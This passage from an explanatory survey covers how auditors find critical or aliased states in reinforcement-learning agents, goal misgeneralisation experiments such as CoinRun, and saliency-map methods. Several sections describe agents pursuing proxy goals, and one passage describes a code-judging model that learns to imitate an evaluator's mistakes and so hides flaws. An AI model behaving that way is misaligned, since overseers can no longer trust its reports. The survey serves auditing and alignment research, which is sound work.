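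The paper also derives upper limits on the error of a learned value function. If the function depends only on what the agent remembers, the limit includes an aliasing term, which grows with the difference between what the agent's full history implies about the hidden state and what its memory implies. The term disappears if the value function has access to the true state. Researchers can often provide that access when training in a simulator, because the trained policy can run without the value function.

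The proof covers only linear value functions and a fixed rule for updating the agent's memory, and another error term may grow. A value function of this kind also wouldn't help the memoryless agent at C, which still couldn't know which way to turn. But it should help an auditor, because it would give separate action values for green and purple and so reveal the gap of 1.

### Recurrent networks that merge states

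A recurrent neural network carries forward a summary of earlier steps, so in principle it can keep any distinction that matters. El Asri and Trischler (2019) found in *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* that small recurrent networks sometimes lose distinctions even when the current state is fully visible.

In a maze from McCallum's 1996 doctoral thesis, the agent makes two decisions. The first carries a penalty of 0.5 for going right and 0.7 for going left. At the second, going right is best on both branches, but the reward is 0.7 on the right-hand branch and 1 on the left-hand one. The best total is 0.3, from going left and then right. An agent that treats the two branches as the same place has no reason to take the longer left-hand route, and ends up with 0.2.

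El Asri and Trischler trained each type of agent 50 times, and every run that failed settled on the 0.2 policy. The table shows how many runs failed for two common kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU. The *baseline* is an estimate of the expected return, produced here by the same network that chooses the actions.

| Training method | LSTM failures | GRU failures |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 14 | 10 |
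| Policy gradient with entropy bonus | 6 | 1 |
| Policy gradient with baseline | 11 | 0 |
| Policy gradient with both | 7 | 0 |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | 5 | 2 |

Two simpler networks without recurrence never failed. When El Asri and Trischler changed the rewards so that the best actions differed between the two branches, the LSTM never failed and the GRU failed four times. The contrast was sharper in a version where each action consisted of two tokens. The agent failed in 46 of 50 runs when the best actions were the same on both branches, in 15 when only the first token was the same, and in 5 when the best actions were different.

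The proposed explanation is that a policy-gradient network only has to output action probabilities. Two states with the same best action need almost the same output, so training may give them almost the same internal representation. A network that estimates action values has to distinguish the two states because their rewards differ.

This is good evidence that sharing a best action makes failure more likely, but I am less sure that the merging itself causes the failures. Without a baseline, the update at the first decision uses the rewards the agent actually received, so it doesn't have the aliasing bias in the Tiger example. The longer route is also better only if the agent goes right at the second decision more than five-sixths of the time, and some agents may have committed to the shorter route before they went right that often. In a successful run, the two representations also became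 nearly identical once the agent had stopped visiting the worse branch, and by then merging did no harm.

El Asri and Trischler saw something similar in a text game that takes 11 actions to win and requires the agent to go west twice. After the first trip, the agent has to take a key and go back east. After the second, it has to put a bottle of shampoo in a chest. The agent failed in 45 of 50 runs without an entropy bonus, in 22 without a baseline, and in 3 with both. As the network's representations of the two situations became more alike, the agent became more likely to go east after the second trip instead of using the chest.

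### Habits that take the place of memory

In the experiments by Suau and colleagues, the agent's own behaviour creates the aliasing. Their main example, the Frozen T-Maze, also begins with a green or purple signal that the agent must remember. The reward is 1 for reaching the matching goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. Unlike the memoryless agent above, this agent receives its past observations as input and can always see its location.

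A trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, and each path leads to a different goal. After its first move, the agent can infer the colour from its location, so it can ignore the signal and still get the maximum return as long as nothing pushes it off its path. Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method, could then no longer choose the correct goal.

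The formal definition compares what usually happens with what happens under an intervention. If Φ(s) is the part of the state that the agent uses, the policy confounds it when

expected reward given Φ(s) and a ≠ expected reward given do(Φ(s)) and a

for some state and action, or when the same inequality holds for the next state. The "do" means that someone sets Φ(s) to a given value and considers every state consistent with it, including those the policy would never reach. An agent that follows its usual path and arrives at the green goal always earns 1. An agent placed there by hand may earn 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

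Suau and colleagues confirmed that the agents had stopped using the signal. They swapped its colour in the agents' recorded observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced these probabilities near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it no longer influenced them there, but its influence at the starting square had grown.

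An agent can also fail to tell states apart when its sensors show everything. In a maze called Diversion, the agent observes its row and column, but its preferred route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row. It then fails when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

Training on more varied experience often helped. The DQN agents, which learn from a store of past steps, kept performing optimally in the altered versions of all three test mazes, whereas PPO got worse after it had committed to a route. With a store of 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, DQN also got worse on the ice unless it kept taking a random action 10% of the time. PPO didn't get worse on the ice if random actions replaced 20% of its own. In the third maze, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It learned that being near the door meant having the key, and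 random actions didn't correct this.

These averages come from ten training runs per method in very simple mazes, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings. They suggest that it explains some earlier findings, such as Atari agents that memorise sequences of actions and simulated robots that fail when they start in another agent's posture. Here the agent's own policy makes a misleading feature reliable, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the training environment usually does.

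A small change to the example maze shows why this matters for finding critical states. Suppose the agent can still tell at C which door it used at A, and has learned to take the left door after green and the right door after purple. It no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can choose which way to turn based on the door it used. If we force it through the other door, it turns the wrong way at C and fails. The value gap at A is still 0 if we assume optimal play afterwards, but it is 1 under the agent's actual policy, so the agent's habit has made A critical.

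### Detecting aliased states

Early detectors looked for value estimates that never settle. Jodogne and Piater (2007), in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, explain that Whitehead and Ballard and Chrisman both used the sign of the corrections that Q-learning makes. After each step, the correction is proportional to

Δ = reward + γ max Q(next observation, a′) − Q(current observation, a)

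where γ is the discount factor. In a deterministic environment without aliasing, Δ shrinks to 0 as the agent learns. For the memoryless agent in the maze, turning left at C gives a Δ of about 0.5 after green and −0.5 after purple, however long it trains. At A and B, Δ settles at 0, so this test points directly to C.

The test needs only learned action values and a record of the agent's steps, but it can't distinguish aliasing from chance. If a coin toss after the agent's turn decided which exit was correct, Δ would vary in the same way, even though more information couldn't help the agent choose. The methods also handle aliased states differently. Whitehead and Ballard's system learns to direct its visual attention so that it avoids ambiguous views, which works for a restricted class of problems. Chrisman's approach builds a short-term memory.

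Jodogne and Piater look for visual features that explain the variance of Δ. Their agent starts by treating all images as the same. Whenever the variance for some action exceeds a threshold, the algorithm looks for a feature that splits the images into two groups with significantly different values of Δ. In a simulated maze with a patterned floor, it picked 200 of 2,298 possible features and sorted the images into 205 classes. With a photograph of a subway station as the floor, it picked 144 of 3,739 features, and the resulting policy was nearly optimal. Here the images contained all the necessary information, and the agent had to learn which parts to use.

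McCallum applied the same principle to past observations. If an action's return depends on what the agent saw earlier, the agent should remember that observation. At C, turning left always succeeds after green and never after purple, so the agent should remember the signal. In the coin-toss version, no earlier observation would make a difference. However, McCallum's *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* notes that this method and several alternatives require a very large number of training steps.

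Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, compare two estimates of the same value. One looks a single step ahead and relies on the estimated value of the next observation, as in the Tiger example. The other averages the complete returns that actually followed. A parameter λ moves between them, from 0 for the one-step estimate to 1 for complete returns. The *lambda discrepancy* is the overall size of the difference between the two sets of action values:

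Λ = ‖Q(λ₁) − Q(λ₂)‖

The discrepancy is always 0 if each observation identifies the state. Allen and colleagues also prove that if one policy produces a nonzero discrepancy in an environment, almost every policy does.

Suppose the memoryless agent in the maze always crosses the ledge and turns left at C. The complete returns average 1 after a green signal and 0 after a purple one. The one-step estimate is 0.5 for both, because both signals lead to the same view of A. At A, B and C, both methods give 0.5. The difference at the signal shows that the agent's view lacks information, but it doesn't show that the agent needs that information at C.

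If the agent turned left exactly half the time, the discrepancy would vanish. This is one of the rare exceptions the theorem allows, but an entropy bonus would push the agent towards this policy because neither turn is better on average. A small change to the policy would bring the discrepancy back, so it seems wise to test more than one policy.

A few environments have no discrepancy under any policy. In Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. Neither colour is informative by itself, so the two estimates always agree. A method that considers one past observation at a time would also miss the aliasing. Allen and colleagues found that giving the agent almost any random one-bit memory was enough to reveal it.

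Another approach is to learn a graph of the hidden states, with the agent's actions as the links between them. A good graph of the maze would contain two separate versions of C that look the same. An explicit model like this remains useful if the agent's goal changes. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) learns a model of this kind from sequences of random actions and the observations that follow. The paper also shows that such sequences can't always separate every hidden state, so some may stay grouped together with any algorithm.

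All of these tests can miss policy confounding if they use only the agent's normal runs. While the agent keeps to its usual path, its location does predict the reward, the value estimates agree, and nothing looks inconsistent. To detect the confounding, someone has to force the agent off its path or change the signal, as Suau and colleagues did.

A detector may also make the opposite error and flag merging that doesn't matter. The darkness in the Tiger example hides the true state, but the agent can act optimally without knowing it. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) points out in its review of earlier statistical tests that a representation may fail to predict what happens next and still be good enough for a particular task. It proposes testing directly whether the representation is good enough for the task.

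### Larger problems

In the most demanding experiments with the lambda discrepancy, Allen and colleagues used it to train agents. They gave a recurrent PPO agent two value networks with different values of λ and penalised differences between the networks' estimates. They tested the agent on Battleship, on a version of Pac-Man in which it can sense only its immediate surroundings, and on two sizes of RockSample, where a robot with unreliable sensors looks for valuable rocks. Battleship has at least 2¹⁰⁰ states and Pac-Man about 5⁴⁰⁰.

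Over 30 runs per method, agents trained with the penalty learned significantly faster and achieved better final results in all four environments. In the larger RockSample, the ordinary agents quickly learned to leave for a reward of 10 and never improved, while the agents with the penalty learned better policies. The discrepancy is therefore informative even in very large environments and before the value estimates are accurate. Allen and colleagues did not use it to identify particular aliased states, and the example maze suggests that this would be harder.

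Testing a detector properly requires knowing the true hidden state. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) therefore trained agents on finite automata, small artificial systems whose hidden state changes according to known rules. Allchin used a *probe*, a separate model that tries to read the true state from the agent's network. If the probe fails, the network has probably not kept track of the state. If the probe succeeds but the agent still does badly, the problem is how the agent uses the information.

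The agents had particular trouble with *permutation automata*, in which no input leads from two different states to the same one. An agent that has lost track of such a system can't use a sequence of inputs to bring it back to a known state. The probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata. In most of these failures the agent also earned little reward, so an auditor would have noticed the problem. In a few, though, the agent earned a high reward without having learned the state.

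## States that reveal which goal or policy was learned

An agent may do the right thing for the wrong reason, so an auditor can lack information about the agent, much as the agent lacks information about its situation in an aliased state.

Suppose that in every training episode of the example maze, a lamp visible from C hangs over the correct exit. The agent can now succeed by turning towards the lamp, without remembering the signal. An agent that follows the signal and one that follows the lamp would make the same turns throughout training and earn the same return.

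This makes C an *ambiguous state*, where the same action is best under several candidate goals. In a *discriminating state*, the best action depends on the goal. To make C discriminating, someone has to hang the lamp over the wrong exit. Removing the lamp would be less informative, since an agent that had learned to follow it would still guess correctly half the time.

The reward depends on the signal, so the value gap at C is 1 wherever the lamp hangs. A state with no gap can also reveal which goal or policy the agent learned. If a second lamp hung over the left door at A, an agent that heads for any lamp it sees would always go left, although both doors are equally good.

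| Situation | Value gap | Agent that follows the signal | Agent that follows lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no lamp | 0 | either door | either door |
| A, lamp over the left door | 0 | either door | left door |
| C, lamp over the correct exit | 1 | correct turn | correct turn |
| C, lamp over the wrong exit | 1 | correct turn | wrong turn |

The size of the value gap therefore doesn't indicate whether a state is discriminating. The lamp at A is a weaker test than the one at C, though, because an agent might have learned to follow lamps only at the junction.

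A likelihood ratio shows how much an auditor can learn from one turn. Suppose either kind of agent takes its preferred turn with probability 0.99. When an agent turns towards the correct exit, the evidence that it follows the signal rather than the lamp is

ratio = P(turn if it follows the signal) / P(turn if it follows the lamp)

Suppose the agent learned either to seek the correct exit or to seek the lamp. When the lamp is over the correct exit, the likelihood ratio for a correct turn is 0.99/0.99 = 1. Ratios from separate episodes multiply, so a million correct turns still give a ratio of 1. When the lamp is over the wrong exit, a single correct turn gives a ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99. An auditor who initially thought the two goals equally likely would then be 99% sure that the agent learned to seek the correct exit.

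*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole training environment. The environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies throughout training. If the goals lead to very different behaviour elsewhere, and the training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training, then the method might produce an agent with the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. That depends on which goal the network learns more easily, which only experiments can show.

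### Moving the coin in CoinRun

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a route, but it never had to choose between the coin and the end of the level.

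Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. Because an agent can touch a coin by accident, they calculated how often it would have hit an invisible one. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed the moved coin less often than they calculated for an invisible coin, so it didn't completely ignore coins.

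Moving the coin showed that the agent had the wrong goal but not which one. It might have learned to move right, or to reach the wall at the end. To distinguish between these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through every time, which fits "move right".

The agent's value network instead gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Value gaps calculated from such a network can be seriously misleading. Near a moved coin, the estimated gap between collecting it and running past would be close to zero, even though an agent that runs past can lose the whole reward.

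An agent can learn a proxy that doesn't perfectly match the true goal during training. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the size of the region in the top right corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

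Langosco and colleagues also needed to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how well two kinds of model explain a run: agents that try to reach some goal, and "devices" that react to what they see by fixed rules. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low but the agent models explain the run better. In a grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that runs towards the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 for runs that wandered at random until they met a memorised path. These runs were scripted and the setting was very simple. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings.

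### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

When several goals are consistent with training, it would help to predict which one the agent is likely to adopt. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Because the maze contained no other objects, an agent could succeed by looking for red things or for crosses.

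They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 possible objects made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. A maze with a red ring and a blue cross, for example, would show whether an agent trained on red crosses relied more on colour or shape.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in their training required this. For the agents trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating. In 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

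Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. Both teams used convolutional networks and PPO, so it seems unsafe to assume that agents will prefer the same feature in every environment.

Agents also still valued features of the first object after a second stage of training with a different object. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more important to the agent, and the agent learned less about the new object.

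Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, and gives each feature a *saliency*, which controls how quickly the agent learns to value it. In the simplest case, after training on one object, another object with only the same shape gets this share of the first one's value:

share = s² / (s² + c²)

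where s is the saliency of the shape and c that of the colour. If s is twice c, an object with the right shape is worth 80% as much as the original, and one with the right colour only 20%. The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another.

The version of the model fitted only to agents with one stage of training could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, even though the experiments showed that order can matter. Each agent came from only one training run. The approach could help an auditor decide which ambiguities to test first, but the researchers had to list the relevant features, and a real environment may contain many that nobody has thought of.

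### Choosing training levels by regret

A designer can prevent goal misgeneralisation by training in situations where the possible goals call for different behaviour, but may not know which situations those are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that look for them automatically.

They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than a chosen amount of true return. The lamp at A wouldn't make a level distinguishing, because heading for it loses no true return. Rewards can't correct an agent there, but an auditor could still learn something by watching which door it takes.

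The methods rely on *regret*, which is the return an agent misses in a particular level:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

Suppose the lamp hangs over the wrong exit in 1% of training episodes. An agent that always follows the lamp and makes no other mistakes earns an average return of 0.99, so its average regret is 0.01. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible return could therefore produce this agent. If an adversary could choose the episodes, it would always hang the lamp over the wrong exit, and the agent's regret would be 1.

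Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall in average return that training tolerates. *Minimax regret* training instead minimises worst-case regret. An agent whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible will also be within that margin of the best return, whatever mixture of the available levels it later meets. The proof assumes an ideal adversary and does not establish whether a practical algorithm can find such an agent.

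The experiments used three grid worlds based on earlier examples. In two, a mouse had to find cheese. The cheese was usually in a corner in one world and on a dish in the other. The third world had keys and chests. When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mixture, the agent learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, or about 1% in the game with the dish. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to help a great deal, so no single share seems to be safe for every game.

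Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with two regret-based methods. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method they tried learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret calculations did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

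Exact calculations require knowing the best possible return in each level, which is rarely practical. The alternative was the highest return the agent had earned in that level. ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did in the game with keys and chests.

The maze shows why such estimates can fail. An agent that always follows the lamp gets no reward when the lamp hangs over the wrong exit. Its best return on that level is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0 and the level appears useless for training. A single accidental success would raise the estimate to 1, but in a complicated level the agent may never have one.

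The methods also need a source of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy goal. If the original mixture contained none, ACCEL could find them only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. The methods have a major advantage over those that compare a list of candidate goals, because nobody had to specify the proxy goal. However, high regret shows only that the agent did badly, so an auditor still has to work out whether it had the wrong goal or lacked the necessary skill.

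More basically, the reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels. Friedl and colleagues describe a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The model might learn to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These two goals lead to different answers only on code with a flaw that the engineer misses, and there the engineer's label rewards the wrong answer.

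They prove that if the model can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes in training, every model that performs optimally in training will imitate the evaluator. Choosing levels by regret would make this worse, because a model that correctly reported the flaw would have high regret under the engineer's labels.

### Probing states

Another approach is to find states where an agent's actions show how well it will do overall. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States*, trained a value function that can evaluate many different policies. It never sees a policy's parameters directly. Instead, it uses the actions that the policy would take in a fixed set of *probing states*:

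predicted return = f(π(s₁), π(s₂), ..., π(s_K))

where π(s₁) is the policy's action in the first probing state, and f is a neural network. The states start out as random numbers. Training compares the prediction with the return each policy actually earned, then adjusts both f and the states to reduce the error. The states therefore move towards situations in which good and bad policies tend to act differently.

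In the maze without the lamp, three probing states would be enough: B, C after green and C after purple. If p is the probability of the right action in each, the return is

p(B) × [p(C, green) + p(C, purple)] / 2

Faccio and colleagues used 200 probing states in their main experiments with simulated robots, but some robots needed far fewer. For Swimmer, a jointed swimming robot, they trained a value function with five probing states and picked three of them by hand. They recorded the actions a near-optimal policy took in those three states, then trained a new, randomly initialised network to output the same actions. The new policy achieved a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, a copy made with five states achieved 2,200, compared with 2,450 for the original. For the two-legged Walker, training produced a return above 2,000 only when the value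 function had at least 50 probing states.

A policy's actions in three probing states don't determine its actions in all the others, since infinitely many functions pass through any three points. The new network filled in the rest, mostly by acting as it would in the nearest probing state and changing its actions smoothly in between. This happened to work for Swimmer, but a policy with many abrupt changes in action would presumably need many more probing states, and a different kind of network might fill the gaps differently.

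The probing states can be situations that the agent never visits, or even impossible ones, because they are lists of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Two of the five Hopper states were physically invalid. In Swimmer, the agent never came close to one of the three states, but the policy's answer there was still essential because it determined what the agent did when it was far from the other two.

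Some probing states resemble critical states in that they have a large value gap. In one Hopper state, the robot fell almost immediately if it did nothing, but a single action from a good policy kept it upright for longer. Faccio and colleagues present this as evidence that probing states capture critical situations, though they don't measure how often this happens.

Probing states reveal how much return a policy will earn, but not necessarily its goal. If the lamp always hangs over the correct exit, an agent that follows the signal and one that follows the lamp earn the same return. Training a value function on those returns therefore does not favor probing states that distinguish the two agents. That would require some returns from episodes with the lamp in the wrong place.

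### Looking for disagreement

A researcher comparing two policies can search directly for states where they choose different actions. *I Don't Think So* does this with an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS. One agent controls the run while the algorithm checks at every step what the other would do. When they disagree, the second agent takes over for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm records the states that agent visits, then returns to the point of disagreement and lets the first agent continue. The agents later swap roles, because each reaches different parts of the environment.

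Showing where two agents disagree avoids a weakness of summaries based on the value gap. Two competent agents often have large value gaps in the same states and act identically in them, so their summaries may look alike even if the agents act differently in many other states. In a study with 74 participants, people identified the better of two agents playing the game Frogger more often from disagreements than from HIGHLIGHTS summaries.

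A long run may contain thousands of disagreements, most of them trivial, such as overtaking a car on the left or the right. DISAGREEMENTS ranks them by comparing the states that the two agents have reached when the fixed number of steps is up:

importance = |V(first agent's last state) − V(second agent's last state)|

Here V is the sum of the two agents' estimates of the state's value, rescaled to be comparable. The score is high if both agents' estimates place one agent in a much better position than the other at the end.

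This works well for finding the better player but poorly for finding a difference in goals. If the lamp hangs over the wrong exit, and each agent gives its own preferred exit a value of 1 and the other a value of 0, the two estimates add up to 1 at either exit. The importance is therefore 0, and the most revealing disagreement in the maze would come last in the ranking.

*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses a similar procedure to study what agents prefer. It also runs both policies for a set number of steps from each disagreement and records the states where they end up. Comparing those end states, without adding the agents' values together, would show that one agent tends to finish under the lamp and the other at the exit that matches the signal.

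Both methods can find disagreements only in the environments where they run the agents. The two maze agents would never disagree about C in the original training episodes.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, don't need a second policy. They start from the reward function that a person wants an agent to have and construct a short test for any agent, much like a driving test. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In any state, an agent with weights w will prefer action a to action b if

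w · [Φ(a) − Φ(b)] > 0

where Φ(a) is the expected total of each feature after taking action a. Each comparison rules out some possible weights, and the test drops any comparison that the others make redundant.

In the maze, one feature might be whether the agent reaches the exit that matches the signal, with weight w₁, and another whether it reaches the exit with the lamp, with weight w₂. During training, the correct exit has both features and the wrong exit has neither, so a correct turn shows only that w₁ + w₂ > 0. If the lamp is over the wrong exit, a correct turn shows that w₁ > w₂, which is what the auditor wants to know.

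Brown and colleagues compared their tests with one based on Huang and colleagues' critical states, which checks the agent's action wherever the gap between the best action's value and the average is large. In a small island world, an agent had to reach a goal and stay out of the water. Two questions about which of two routes the agent preferred were enough to verify its reward function, while the critical-state test included many redundant questions about single actions. For example, several squares beside the water might all have large gaps, but each would test the same thing. Across a range of random grid worlds, the critical-state test needed more questions than the alternatives and worked well only when the threshold for a large gap was carefully tuned.

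Asking an agent for single actions in a short test can never prove that it has exactly the right values, because a policy that chooses at random might answer differently next time. The proofs for the other kinds of question assume that the agent acts optimally for some combination of the listed features. If the list omits a feature that matters, such as the lamp's position, testers won't know to vary it.

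Disagreement methods have the same problem, since someone must first supply the rival policies or goals. Training several agents on the same levels and looking for where they differ might be an easy way to find some rivals. But Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of wrong behaviour in agents trained from several random seeds. If all the agents have learned to run right, they will agree with one another even as they run past the coin.

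## Saliency maps: which parts of a state a decision depends on

A *saliency map* shows which parts of an observation most affect the policy's output, usually as coloured patches over a game frame or camera image. It can suggest features for an auditor to vary when testing what the agent responds to.

A saliency map compares the parts of one observation, whereas the value gap, policy entropy and action replacement compare one state with another. An auditor may want both. In the example maze, the value gap shows that the turn at C matters, and a saliency map may show whether the agent chose that turn because of the lamp.

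### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the current frame, run the policy on the result, and measure how much the output changes:

saliency of the patch = ½ Σ (score before − score after)²

The sum runs over the actions, and the scores are the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. Using the estimated state value instead of the scores gives a second map, which shows what the value estimate depends on. The blurring is repeated at every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels needs 256 blurred versions. Blurring was chosen because covering a patch with a grey square would add edges and colours that might themselves affect the output.

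To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues planted a shortcut in three Atari games. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves and added a few pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's preferred move. For control agents, the same pixels had random values. Both groups played at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly, because only the first group relied on the hints. This was a fairly easy test, since the hints were separate from everything else on the screen and the researchers knew where to look.

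### Effects on the chosen action: SARFA

A feature can affect the policy's output but have little to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a chess position in which White moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. Removing White's queen would lower the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it, although it has no part in the trap. Removing one of Black's pawns would make a different move more attractive, so these methods highlight that pawn too.

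Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to ignore both effects. It removes one feature at a time, such as a chess piece, and recalculates the action values. A softmax converts the values into a share for each action:

P(s, a) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over all the actions b. If a is the chosen action and s′ is the state without the feature, the first quantity is the drop in the chosen action's share:

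Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a)

If removing the feature lowers every value equally, as with White's queen, Δp is zero. The second quantity concerns the other actions. SARFA recalculates their shares without the chosen action and measures how far removing the feature changes them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It then combines the two quantities:

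K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is high only when both are high. A feature like Black's pawn, which mainly changes how other moves compare with each other, has a large D and a low S.

In 100 chess puzzles, SARFA identified the pieces that three experts had marked as important more accurately than two earlier methods did, and its maps also helped chess players solve puzzles. But agreement with experts is only indirect evidence about the agent, because an agent may find the right move for reasons an expert wouldn't think of.

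The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose an agent in the maze follows the lamp at C, and removing the lamp changes its action values from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each. There is only one other action, so D is 0 and K is 1. Δp is 0.23 and the lamp's saliency is 0.38. If the correct exit gave a reward of 10 instead of 1, the saliency would be 0.67, although the agent would depend on the lamp just as much.

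*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared five methods and found that none was best overall. SARFA best captured what the action values depended on, while two others were better for state values. The maps also depended on how each method altered the image, so a researcher has to decide which alterations are meaningful.

### What a map of C can show

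A saliency map might show whether an agent follows the lamp or the signal, without the need to move the lamp. The table gives the lamp's saliency, computed with Greydanus and colleagues' formula, for four agents that each turn correctly 99% of the time when the lamp is over the correct exit.

| What the agent uses at C | Saliency of the lamp | Correct turns if the lamp is over the wrong exit |
|---|---|---|
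| The remembered signal | 0 | 99% |
| The lamp | 5.3 | 1% |
| Both, with more weight on the signal | 0.6 | 80% |
| The lamp if there is one, otherwise the signal | 0 | 1% |

The map correctly separates the first two agents but fails on the last one. When the lamp disappears, that agent falls back on the signal and makes the same turn, so the lamp looks irrelevant. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that testing features one at a time can produce incorrect maps in this way. They add that removing features can't show the importance of an absence, such as an empty square on a chessboard.

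A map of the frame at C can't highlight the remembered signal, because the signal isn't in that frame. The first agent's map would be blank, and so would the map of an agent that always turned left. To see the signal's influence, someone would have to change it in the earlier frame and compare the agent's behaviour at C, much as Suau and colleagues swapped the colour in recorded observations.

Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the influence of a recurrent network's memory directly, by shrinking its contents by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any change at that moment. Even a clear result would show only that the memory mattered, without showing what it contained.

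### Testing the explanations

People usually go from observing that an agent responds to a patch to explaining what the agent is doing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how well researchers had supported such explanations. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

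Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations drawn from saliency maps in editable versions of two Atari games. They recommend stating which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should follow. A researcher can then change the game itself and check the prediction. Moving an object within the game gives a realistic alternative, whereas blurring can create images that the game would never produce.

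The first came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often make a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel is often salient. If this is because they have learned to aim at tunnels, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

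The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was surprisingly salient, which suggested that the agent was using it to decide where to go next. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the score at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant and making it count down. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts but hardly affected the score's saliency.

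Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship over 1,000 frames between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although by eye enemies had also seemed more salient when they were close, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency was never further from zero than 0.063.

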